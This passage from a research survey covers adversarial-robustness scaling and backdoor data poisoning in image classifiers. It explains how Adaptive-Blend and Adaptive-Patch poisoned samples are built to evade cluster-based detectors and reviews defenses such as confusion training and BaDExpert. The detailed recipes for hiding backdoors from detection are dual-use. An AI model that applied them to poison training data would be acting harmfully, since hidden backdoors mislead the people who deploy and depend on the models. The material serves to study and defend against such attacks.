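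They also measured how the number of synthetic images affected robust accuracy. With training length fixed, a smaller network reached 54.37% with no synthetic images, 62.76% with 500,000, 63.35% with one million and 64.53% with 50 million. Beyond the first 500,000, extra images helped mainly by making longer training worthwhile. Without synthetic images, the network overfitted, and its robust accuracy fell by 9 points between its peak and the end of training. With 20 million, it kept improving for six times as long and reached 67.31%.

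The last row comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In April 2026, their model still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, at 73.71%, and the model by Wang and colleagues still led the CIFAR-100 ranking, at 42.66%.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models to predict how much further this approach could go. They fitted the loss under attack to a formula of the form

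L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms but leave E, the floor. Poorer synthetic images raise both B and E. The fit showed that earlier teams had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same computation as Wang and colleagues, a network less than a third the size reached 71.59%.

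But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed. An extrapolation that long is uncertain, but a small error in it wouldn't make the computation feasible. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, including Sehwag, had also concluded in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that scale alone would not be enough. One alternative is to use more than each generator's images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from also training classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

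Robust models also remain less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the gap is smaller for the newest robust models but still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

### The cost of generation and the effect of wrong labels

Generating images also took a lot of computing time in 2021. One million CIFAR-10 images took Sehwag and colleagues 23.8 hours on four graphics cards, so 10 million would take about ten days. Each small ImageNet image took about eleven times as long. Researchers can share the images, so each set has to be generated only once, and the newer model that Wang and colleagues used needs about 20 steps per image instead of 250. Adversarial training on the images must be repeated for every new model.

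Wrong labels on synthetic images did limited harm. Sehwag and colleagues compared three labeling classifiers, all at least 98.5% accurate on real test images, and found that they disagreed on up to 10% of the synthetic ones. Some of those images were so poor that a person couldn't label them either. Discarding the most doubtful ones raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. Gowal and colleagues used a labeler that was only 74.47% accurate. Their network still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with a good labeler and about 54.4% with no synthetic images.

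Labels can also be wrong in the test itself, because an attack within the standard budget can sometimes change a small picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Three members of Bartoldson's team labeled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best model. Their answers matched the original labels about 64% of the time, around 25 points less often than on the unaltered versions. If people labeled all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

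Three researchers from the team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 of the images as invalid, including some that seemed to show the wrong object. Excluding these images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact number is uncertain because the three human judges came from the same team, but part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 appears to come from the benchmark rather than the models.

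## 2022: backdoor attacks built to defeat cluster-based detection

Extra training data helps only if nobody has tampered with it. Companies often gather images automatically or pay contractors to label them, so outsiders can slip in samples that plant a backdoor.

Suppose an attacker controls 150 of the 50,000 photographs a company uses to train a traffic-sign classifier. The attacker adds a small yellow sticker to the sign in each one and labels them all "speed limit", so the classifier learns to label any sign with the sticker as a speed limit. The sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label. The attack success rate is the share of stickered test images that get this label.

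Members of the Princeton group had already studied backdoors and related attacks that tamper with the model directly. In 2019 Bhagoji, Mittal and two co-authors showed that one malicious participant in federated learning could make the shared model misclassify chosen inputs by scaling up its update so that averaging it with the others didn't cancel it out. The 2022 backdoor paper that Qi and Xie wrote without Mittal described subnet replacement, in which the attacker overwrites a narrow slice of a deployed network with a small network that responds to the trigger. Both attackers have much more control over the model than someone who can only contribute training samples.

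### Why poisoned samples form a cluster

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and the last layer computes the label from that list. When researchers plotted these representations for all samples labeled with the target class, the poisoned ones usually formed a cluster separate from the clean ones. Latent separability is the assumption that this will happen.

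Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, suggested two reasons why poisoned samples separate from clean ones. One is that the network responds too strongly to the trigger. Suppose a picture of a stop sign gives the network 10 points of evidence for "stop". For the network to label a stickered stop sign "speed limit", the sticker must contribute more than 10 points for "speed limit". It could contribute 30, since every stickered training image is labeled "speed limit". This large contribution appears only in poisoned samples and pushes them far from the genuine speed-limit signs.

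The other reason is that the network can learn the backdoor as a separate shortcut. The sticker alone is enough to predict the label, so the network can ignore the rest of the picture, and its representations of poisoned samples then have little in common with those of real speed-limit signs.

Four well-known detectors rely on the separation. Each trains a model on the suspect data and examines the representations one class at a time:

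- Spectral Signature finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the samples that lie farthest along it.
- Activation Clustering splits each class into two groups and removes the smaller one if it is unusually small.
- SCAn models each representation as a class identity plus ordinary variation, such as lighting, that all classes share. It flags a class if two identities explain its samples much better than one.
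- SPECTRE uses statistics that a few outliers can't distort to estimate how the clean samples vary. It then rescales the representations so that this ordinary variation is equal in every direction, which makes the poisoned samples stand out.

The company then retrains its model on the remaining samples. According to their inventors, SCAn and SPECTRE caught almost all poisoned samples while removing very few clean ones.

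Earlier attackers had hidden the separation by controlling the victim's training and adding a loss term that pulled the two groups together. One of them was Reza Shokri, who had worked with Song and Mittal on privacy attacks. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could hide the separation through the training data alone.

### Labeling some triggered samples correctly

In their attacks, some images that contain the trigger keep their true labels. For an image x with true label y, the attacker adds the trigger and assigns the label

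L(x, y) = t with probability 1 − η, or y with probability η

where t is the target label and η is the conservatism ratio. Samples with the target label are payload samples, which plant the backdoor. Those with their true labels are regularization samples, which restrain it. The attacker draws both kinds at random from all classes.

In the road-sign example, the attacker might now label half of the stickered images correctly. A network that gave the sticker 30 points would misclassify the correctly labeled stop signs. The trained network therefore has to give the sticker about 10 points and use details of each photograph to predict the label. This weakens the trigger's signal and defeats the shortcut, because the sticker alone no longer determines the label.

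The backdoor would now fail on many new stop signs, because the sticker barely outweighs the evidence for "stop". So the attacker uses a faint sticker in the training images and a bold one in the actual attack. If the bold sticker counts twice as much, it adds about 20 points, well above the 10 for "stop".

The attacker also varies the trigger from one training image to the next, so the poisoned samples are less likely to form one tight cluster.

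Qi and colleagues built two attacks this way. Adaptive-Blend modifies an older attack called Blend, which lays a faint picture over the whole image:

x̃ = (1 − α) · x + α · T

Here T is the trigger picture, originally of Hello Kitty, and α is its opacity. In training, Adaptive-Blend cuts the trigger into a 4-by-4 grid and adds a random half of the pieces to each image at an opacity of 0.15. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight pieces from 16, so few training images share the same pattern. The attack uses the whole picture at an opacity of 0.2. With η at 1/2, there is one regularization sample for every payload sample.

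Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches. Each poisoned training image gets one at 20% to 50% opacity, and the attack uses two together at full opacity. Patches usually cause stronger separation than blended pictures, so η is 2/3, or two regularization samples for every payload sample.

Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks target the assumption that all four detectors share, much as Tramèr and colleagues had recommended for adversarial examples. The attacker doesn't optimize against any particular detector.

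### Results on CIFAR-10

The main test used 150 payload samples, 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and ResNet-20, a small network. Qi and colleagues compared their attacks with six earlier ones. Among these, BadNet uses a fixed patch, while ISSBA and Dynamic create a different trigger for each image. CL poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. TaCT's trigger works on only one class of image.

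The table shows the share of payload samples that each detector removed and how often the attack succeeded before and after cleaning with SPECTRE.

| Attack | Success, no defense | Spectral Signature | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| BadNet | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
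| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| CL | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE's results are the strongest evidence that the new attacks evade detection because of their design. It caught nearly every sample from the six earlier attacks and almost none from the new ones. Activation Clustering and SCAn also missed ordinary Blend completely, so their failure against Adaptive-Blend doesn't show that the new design helped it evade them.

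The test favored the detectors. Qi and colleagues gave Spectral Signature and SPECTRE the number of payload samples to look for, which a real defender would not know. They also ran each detector on models trained with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the images) and reported the better result.

Adaptive-Blend adds 300 altered images in total, counting the regularization samples, while most of the earlier attacks add only 150. This difference doesn't seem to explain why Adaptive-Blend is harder to detect, because the earlier attacks became easier to catch when Qi and colleagues raised them to 300. SCAn went from removing none of Blend's samples to removing 94.7%.

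The researchers also measured the separation directly with the silhouette score. For each sample, it compares the average distance to its own group, a, with the average distance to the other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If poisoned samples are on average 8 units from each other and 10 from the clean ones, their score is 0.2. A score near zero means the groups overlap. The six earlier attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, while Adaptive-Blend scored 0.11 and Adaptive-Patch scored 0.09.

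### Removing one part at a time

Qi and colleagues tested whether a simpler attack would have worked as well against SPECTRE.

| Version | Success, no defense | Share SPECTRE removed | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| No regularization samples | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| No weaker or varied training triggers | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary Blend, 50 samples | 69.7% | 84.0% | 8.7% |

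The regularization samples account for most of the stealth, but using them alone makes the attack much less successful. Weaker, more varied triggers restore much of the lost success and help hide the poisoned samples. Using fewer poisoned samples is not enough on its own to avoid detection, since SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of Blend's poisoned samples when there were only 50.

Using more regularization samples makes the attack harder to detect but less successful. With 150 payload samples and 50 regularization samples, SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the payload. With 200 regularization samples, it removed none, and the attack succeeded 74.1% of the time with no defense in place. Adding more only weakened the attack, and its success rate fell to 56.5% at 450.

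A similar test on Adaptive-Patch kept its patches but left out the regularization samples. SPECTRE then removed 94.7% of the payload.

Neither technique was entirely new. An early paper on Blend had used fainter triggers in training to hide them from human inspectors, and TaCT includes correctly labeled samples with the trigger. But TaCT takes those samples from only a few chosen classes, and when Qi and colleagues ran TaCT with Adaptive-Patch's four patches, SPECTRE still caught 99.3% of its payload. Their contribution was to combine the two techniques, draw the correctly labeled samples from every class and target latent separability.

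### What the attacks cost

Adaptive-Blend's stealth lowers its success rate, which is 76.5% with no defense, compared with 89.0% for Blend. Adaptive-Patch loses much less. With the same patches, adding regularization samples reduced its success rate from 100.0% to 98.8%.

The number of payload samples also has to fall within a fairly narrow range. With only 50, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 18.1% of the time. At 1,000, or 2% of the training set, both attacks lost much of their stealth because a pattern in so many samples produces a strong signal despite the regularization. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the full training set may misjudge how many samples to add.

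Even at 150 samples, a straight boundary partly separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones, though the two groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks. Qi and colleagues found the best such boundary by using the true list of poisoned samples, which a defender doesn't have. But the test shows that the attacks left a difference that a better detector could find.

Defenses that don't look for clusters sometimes worked. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains a model to imitate a copy of itself fine-tuned on clean data, cut Adaptive-Blend's success rate to 9.5% and Adaptive-Patch's to 19.5%, though accuracy on clean images fell to about 81%. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, cut Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2% but left Adaptive-Blend's at 72.4%.

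### A larger network reveals the samples

The strongest challenge to the attacks came from a paper by the same group, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). It tested confusion training, a different method for finding poisoned samples, against the older detectors. Its main network was ResNet18, which has 11.2 million parameters, compared with 270,000 in the attack paper's ResNet-20. The paper reported that on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE now caught 90.2% of Adaptive-Blend's samples and 77.8% of Adaptive-Patch's. After the network was retrained on the cleaned data, the attacks succeeded only 3.9% and 1.1% of the time, respectively. SCAn and Activation Clustering still caught nothing.

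The network may not explain the whole improvement, because SPECTRE was probably discarding more samples overall in these tests. It wrongly removed 2.0% of the clean samples, compared with 0.5% in the attack paper. But plots of the representations, which don't depend on how many samples a detector removes, also showed much stronger separation on ResNet18.

Representation size alone doesn't determine whether SPECTRE detects the attacks either. The attack paper also tested VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2, whose representations contain 512 and 1,280 numbers, compared with ResNet-20's 64. On both networks, SPECTRE caught no samples from either attack.

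On German traffic signs, SPECTRE again detected none of the poisoned samples from either attack, even with ResNet18. It detected 98.7% of those from ordinary Blend, which suggests that the adaptive design helped. But the comparison is loose because the researchers used the smallest number of poisoned samples that worked for each attack. SPECTRE also missed every poisoned sample from TaCT and from WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, though neither uses the Princeton design.

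These zeros may also exaggerate how well the samples were hidden. As the attack paper configured it, SPECTRE removes samples only from the class that looks most suspicious. If it picks the wrong one of the 43 traffic sign classes, it catches no poisoned samples and scores zero, even if they stand out clearly in the right class.

The ResNet-20 results show that latent separability can fail when an attacker controls only training data, but not that an attacker can rely on it failing. The attacker has to prepare the poisoned samples in advance, while the defender can inspect the training data with any network, remove suspicious samples, and train a different network on the rest. But the defender doesn't know which network will reveal the poisoned samples, and one that works on small photographs of animals and vehicles may fail on traffic signs. Running several networks might help, but it would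 also discard more clean data.

The inventors had no obvious reason to make SPECTRE look good against their own attacks, which adds to the credibility of the ResNet18 result.

### Later tests of the two attacks

Later work helps explain why SPECTRE could succeed where clustering failed. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in a model. With ResNet18, CIFAR-10 and 0.3% poisoning, Adaptive-Blend had a silhouette score of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for Blend. On a second measure, based on the directions in which clean and triggered images differ most, Adaptive-Blend scored 2.10 and Blend 2.08, so the adaptive design had not reduced that difference. Adaptive-Blend seems to break up the cluster but leave a consistent shift in certain directions, which a detector like SPECTRE can use.

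*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for such a shift. From each suspect image's representation, it subtracts the closest mixture of representations of known clean images from the same class. Samples with the same backdoor tend to leave remainders that point in a similar direction, while an unusual but genuine photograph leaves a remainder particular to that photograph. Using 30 clean images per class, the method caught over 99.5% of poisoned samples on average across twelve attacks, including Adaptive-Blend, and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean samples. If each attack counts equally in that average, the method must have caught at least 94% of Adaptive-Blend's samples on CIFAR-10.

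This is strong evidence that the samples remain detectable in the latent representation, but the conditions were easier than in the original test. Yang and colleagues typically poisoned 1% or 5% of the training set, and the Princeton attacks become less stealthy as the number of poisoned samples grows.

Tajalli and colleagues also found that Adaptive-Patch doesn't transfer well to other datasets. It had the smallest footprint of the ten attacks in the latent representation, but at 0.3% poisoning it often failed to plant a working backdoor.

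| Attack, 0.3% poisoning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Patch | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |

A model that never learned the backdoor shows little trace of it. Poisoning more of the training data didn't reliably help, since Adaptive-Patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1% at 5% poisoning. Adaptive-Patch can work on Imagenette if the attacker retunes it. Qi and colleagues had reached 85.7% success there, using fully opaque patches in training and a payload of 1%.

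Other defenders inspect the finished model instead of the training data. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly one class's representation dominates another when the two are mixed. Suppose a defender gradually mixes a "stop" representation into a "speed limit" one. If the label changes to "stop" only when the mixture is 65% "stop", the score is 0.65. A high score means "speed limit" dominates.

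In a preliminary test, the average score for the target label was 0.65 with an ordinary patch backdoor and 0.35 with Adaptive-Patch, while clean models fell in between. The regularization samples that hide the attack from clustering therefore appear to leave a different trace, an unusually low score. Across four datasets, the full method flagged 99.6% to 100% of models carrying either Princeton attack and at most 3.65% of clean models. It needs some clean models to establish a normal range, but no training data.

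*BARBIE* also depends on a regularity that a newer attack doesn't show. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a backdoor that keeps every training label correct and uses few poisoned samples. *BARBIE* flagged 2% of the models with this backdoor and 7.3% of clean models. The target label's average score was about 0.51, within the normal range.

Some defenders now design attacks against their own methods, as the Princeton group did against latent separability. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a detector that separates a class's normal features from those of a backdoor. It performed well against Adaptive-Blend, so its inventors built Adaptive-Blend-2, which mixes features of the target class into the trigger to make the two harder to separate. The detector still worked when those features made up as much as 80% of the blend.

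Attackers have also applied the idea to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled images. In *DSBA* (2026), poisoned and clean samples appear as a single cluster when plotted along the directions in which their representations vary most. Such a plot can miss smaller differences, like the one a straight boundary revealed in the Princeton attacks.

The older detectors can also fail against attacks that don't use the Princeton design. *SAGE* (2026) tests Narcissus and Wicked-BadNets, which both keep every label correct and poison 1% of CIFAR-10. Narcissus uses an optimized trigger, and cleaning the data with SPECTRE cut its success from 91.2% to 12.4%. Wicked-BadNets uses a simple patch but carefully selects which images to poison. It succeeded 89.7% of the time without a defense and 89.6% after SPECTRE.

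## 2022 to 2023: confusion training to find poisoned samples

All four cluster-based detectors train a model on the suspect data in the usual way, then look for traces of poison in the trained model. Qi and colleagues call this the post-hoc workflow and argue that it wastes the defender's main advantage, which is sole control over training once the attacker has handed over the poisoned data. A model used only to expose poisoned samples doesn't have to be accurate, so a proactive defender can train it in whatever way makes those samples stand out.

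### The formal argument

A detector computes some characteristic φ of each sample, such as the label a model assigns to it, and applies a decision rule ξ that flags the sample or lets it pass. TPR is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and FPR is the share of clean ones. With suspect data D and ordinary training A, the best a post-hoc defender can do is

Q = max over ξ of TPR(φ, A(D), ξ), subject to FPR ≤ ε

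A proactive defender also chooses the training procedure:

Q* = max over ξ and A* of TPR(φ, A*(D), ξ), subject to FPR ≤ ε

Q* is never lower than Q, because ordinary training is one of the procedures the proactive defender can choose.

This result compares only the best possible outcomes. A real defender can't calculate the true positive rate (TPR) without already knowing which samples are poisoned, so a badly chosen procedure could still do worse than ordinary training. Experiments are needed to show whether any particular procedure does better.

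### How confusion training works

Qi and colleagues proposed confusion training, which needs a small reserved set of images without triggers. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data in the usual way, so that it learns both the real task and any backdoor, and then makes the network forget the real task but not the backdoor.

Each step of this second phase uses two batches. One comes from the suspect data and keeps its labels. The other, the confusion batch, comes from the reserved set and gets random wrong labels. The loss is

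L = [ ℓ(suspect batch, given labels) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(reserved batch, wrong labels) ] / λ

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. With λ set to 20, the wrong labels carry 19 times as much weight as the given ones. After 6,000 steps, the defender flags the suspect samples whose given labels the network still predicts. The test is the same as in the simplest form of membership inference, but here only poisoned samples should pass it.

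The defender draws new wrong labels at every step. If the labels stayed fixed, the network could memorize them as exceptions and still fit all the suspect data, so the test would flag everything. Excluding the true label from the draw pushes the network's accuracy on clean images below random guessing. The reserved images don't need human labels, because the network from the first phase can label them accurately enough.

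### One round on a toy dataset

Suppose a company has 1,000 photographs of stop, yield and speed-limit signs. Ten of them show stop signs with a yellow sticker but are labeled "speed limit". A network trained on the photographs in the ordinary way fits all 1,000 labels, including the ten wrong ones.

During confusion training, a reserved photograph of a plain stop sign might get the label "yield" at one step and "speed limit" at another. For plain stop signs, 5% of the loss favors "stop", and the other 95% is split evenly between the two wrong labels. If both batches contain the same mix of signs, the network minimizes the loss by giving "stop" a confidence of 5% and each wrong label 47.5%, so it no longer predicts "stop" for the plain stop signs in the company's data.

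None of the reserved photographs has a sticker, so the confusion batches don't teach the network to ignore the sticker. The network might still label nine of the ten stickered signs "speed limit" and, by chance, also match the labels of 40 of the 990 clean photographs. Flagging these matches at this point would remove 49 photographs, only nine of them poisoned.

The full method therefore runs six rounds. After the first, the defender ranks all the photographs by their loss and keeps the half with the lowest. If all ten poisoned photographs are among these 500, their share doubles from 1% to 2%. The defender trains a new network on this half and repeats the process, keeping a fifth of the original dataset, then 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100. Qi and colleagues compare this to distillation. As clean photographs are removed, each new network learns the backdoor more strongly and the real task less well.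 Every ranking covers the whole original dataset, so a poisoned photograph dropped in one round can return in the next.

Before the final flagging, the method identifies possible target classes of the attack. It splits each class into samples the last network still fits and samples it doesn't, then checks whether two bell curves describe the class's representations much better than one. It flags samples only in classes where two curves are much better. This step still relies on latent separability, which the network was trained to exaggerate.

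The whole process took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, compared with 77 for Spectral Signature.

### Detection results

Qi and colleagues used 14 attacks, 11 of them in the main image tests, and compared confusion training with 14 other defenses. They gave the method 2,000 clean images and generally chose the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked. Two attacks not covered earlier are Trojan, which uses a patch, and SIG, which overlays a faint striped pattern on correctly labeled images. The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

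| Attack | Poison rate | SPECTRE caught | Confusion training caught | Clean samples wrongly flagged | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Trojan | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 1.8% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| CL | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.7% | 99.8% | 0.9% |
| SIG | 2.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 0.3% | 80.2% | 0.1% |
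| Dynamic | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.3% | 3.7% |
| ISSBA | 2.0% | 92.8% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 0.6% |
| WaNet | 5.0% | 88.7% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 93.9% | 1.0% |
| TaCT | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.3% | 77.8% | 96.0% | 2.8% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 90.2% | 96.2% | 3.5% | 84.8% | 2.2% |

SPECTRE also cut every attack's success rate below 5% on CIFAR-10, though it used information about the poison rate that confusion training doesn't need. The difference between the two methods was much clearer on German traffic signs, where confusion training caught at least 94.2% of the poisoned samples from every attack, including the four attacks that SPECTRE missed completely, and wrongly flagged at most 2.6% of clean samples.

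Other kinds of defense also failed against some attacks. SentiNet, which looks for small regions that dominate a network's decision, caught 94.4% of Adaptive-Patch's samples on CIFAR-10 but only 1.4% of Adaptive-Blend's, which have no such region. STRIP, which mixes an image with others to see whether the label persists, caught less than 1% of either attack's samples. Qi and colleagues tested 11 of the 14 rival defenses on both datasets. Against each of the 11, TaCT, Adaptive-Patch or Adaptive-Blend succeeded at least 20% of the time on one of the datasets. They tested the other three defenses only on CIFAR-10, where at least three attacks succeeded that often against each.

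Confusion training worked reliably with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121. Qi and colleagues attribute the failures to those two networks being harder to train.

### How many clean samples it discards

At a poison rate of 0.3%, the CIFAR-10 training set contains 150 poisoned images and 49,850 clean ones. Against Adaptive-Blend, confusion training caught about 144 of the poisoned images and discarded about 1,745 clean ones, or about 12 for each poisoned image caught. The ratio was about 10 to 1 for Adaptive-Patch and about 3 to 1 for BadNet.

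The overall loss is small but may be concentrated in one class. Each CIFAR-10 class has about 5,000 images, so if all 1,745 came from the target class, that class lost about a third of its data. When run on a dataset with no poison, the method discarded 2.2% of the images, and accuracy after retraining fell from 94.1% to 92.2%.

On ImageNet, with a poison rate of 1%, the method caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned samples from three attacks and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean images. Qi and colleagues suggest that clean images are harder to memorize in a larger dataset. But each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1% of the images, so discarding the whole target class would score about the same. That class would also be easy to spot, since it contained roughly ten poisoned images for every clean one. This weakens the ImageNet results as evidence that the method can separate poisoned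 from clean images within a class.

The cleaned data was still useful for training other models. A much larger Vision Transformer trained on it reached about 80.7% accuracy, and none of the three attacks worked on it.

The method also worked on Ember, a dataset of numerical features from 600,000 Windows programs, some of them malicious. It caught at least 99.8% of the poisoned samples from two attacks that hide malware from the classifier. It also wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean samples, or about three clean samples for every poisoned one. Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

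### The need for clean images

All these results depend on the reserved set. With 250 clean images instead of 2,000, the method caught 84.3% of Adaptive-Patch's poisoned samples but wrongly flagged 17.2% of clean images. For Adaptive-Blend, it caught 92.7% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 21.4% of clean images, or about 77 clean images for each poisoned one it caught. Accuracy after retraining was still above 91%.

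Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders take their own photographs or use a trusted source. But the clean images in their experiments came from each dataset's official test split, so they closely matched the training data. A company's own photographs of road signs might differ in camera, weather or location, and would then be less effective at making the network forget the clean training images. The reserved set must also be free of triggers, because giving triggered images random labels would weaken the backdoor that the method relies on.

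### The group's own adaptive attacks

Confusion training assumes that a network can still fit the backdoor after it has forgotten the real task. Qi and colleagues tried to break this assumption with an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger changes the predicted label to the class after the correct one, so the network has to recognize the object to give the intended wrong label. Confusion training still caught 86.6% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean ones. After retraining, the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time.

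They also tried to remove the unusual pattern that makes poisoned samples easy to fit, using an attack by Wu and other members of the group in which the trigger is a rotation of the image. Confusion training caught 83.6% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell to 7.2%.

Both attacks used a poison rate of 1%, more than three times the rate of Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend. The all-to-all attacker also gives up choosing a single target label. These concessions reduced detection, but confusion training still defeated both attacks. Both were existing attacks, and neither optimized a trigger against confusion training, so the test was less demanding than the one Tramèr and colleagues recommended for adversarial examples.

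### Triggers made from ordinary features

Qi and colleagues sketched a proof that confusion training, stopped at the right time, separates poisoned from clean samples with high probability. The proof covers a linear classifier with two normally distributed classes and more parameters than samples, and it assumes that the trigger uses different input features from those that distinguish the classes. The method may work less well if an attacker builds the trigger from features of the target class, because erasing what the model learned about that class may also erase the backdoor.

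In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested confusion training with 1,000 clean images against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught at least 95.2% of the poisoned samples from six attacks, but none of the 25 from Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimized trigger. Narcissus still succeeded 100% of the time after retraining. The small number of samples wasn't the reason, because the method missed only 1 of 25 BadNet samples and 2 of 25 Blend samples.

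Pan and colleagues also found that the method needed careful tuning and removed none of the poisoned samples when half of the dataset was poisoned. Their own detector, ASSET, is proactive too. It lowers a network's loss on the clean set and raises it on the most suspicious samples, so poisoned samples end up with a high loss. It caught 92.0% of the Narcissus samples and wrongly flagged 0.34% of clean ones. It also works on unlabeled data, which confusion training can't use.

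Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, exploited the same weakness with an attack called Grond. They used a version of PGD to find one faint pattern that pushes almost any image toward the target class, then added it to correctly labeled images of that class. The table shows how many poisoned samples confusion training found on CIFAR-10, with the number of clean images it wrongly flagged in parentheses.

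| Poisoned samples | BadNet | Adaptive-Patch | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 (1,568) | 1,808 (116) | 2,499 (671) |
| 1,250 | 1,250 (518) | 1,088 (20) | 115 (7,220) |
| 500 | 500 (73) | 494 (570) | 208 (6,690) |
| 250 | 250 (5) | 160 (154) | 90 (6,738) |
| 150 | 150 (222) | 86 (3,825) | 29 (6,349) |

With 150 poisoned samples, confusion training discarded 219 clean images for each Grond sample it found. Grond still succeeded 90.1% of the time with that few samples and no defense, so the attacker lost little effectiveness by using so few. Grond is designed for an attacker who also controls the victim's training. But confusion training trains its own networks on the data, so the trigger is probably why it failed.

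The Adaptive-Patch results are also worse than the original ones. With 150 poisoned samples, the method found 57% of them in Xu and colleagues' tests, compared with 96.0% in the tests by Qi and colleagues, and wrongly flagged nearly three times as many clean images. Xu and colleagues gave most defenses about 500 clean images to work with, but this would not explain the whole gap, since the method caught 84.3% in the original tests with only 250. The result may depend on training details that differed between the two teams.

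Defenders have continued to develop proactive training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a side branch, added to the network, that absorbs the backdoor early in training. The researchers tested this defense against triggers they had designed with PGD to be learned more slowly, so that the branch might miss them. The defense still cut the attack's success rate from 99.99% to 0%.

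### BaDExpert: searching a finished model

Confusion training needs the training data, which many companies don't have because they download finished models. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to finished models in *BaDExpert*. The defender copies the suspect model and briefly trains the copy on clean images with wrong labels, at a low learning rate. The copy loses its ability to do its normal task but keeps the backdoor, which makes it a "backdoor expert".

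The defender also trains a second copy on the same images with correct labels, which preserves the normal task and weakens the backdoor. When a new image x arrives, the original model predicts a label y, and the defender calculates

score = (second copy's confidence in y) / (expert's confidence in y)

A low score means the image probably contains a trigger. Suppose the original model labels a stop sign with a sticker on it "speed limit". If the expert gives that label a confidence of 0.95 and the second copy gives it 0.30, the score is about 0.3. For a plain stop sign, the expert might give "stop" a confidence of 0.02 and the second copy might give it 0.97, so the score would be about 49. With a threshold of 1, the system would reject the first image and accept the second.

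With 2,000 clean images, BaDExpert cut the average success rate of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 5.1%, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Its average AUROC was 99.0%, compared with 83.5% for the best competing detector. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. With only 200 clean images, BaDExpert's AUROC against the Blend attack fell to about 90%. On ImageNet, it reduced the success rates of five attacks to at most 4.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

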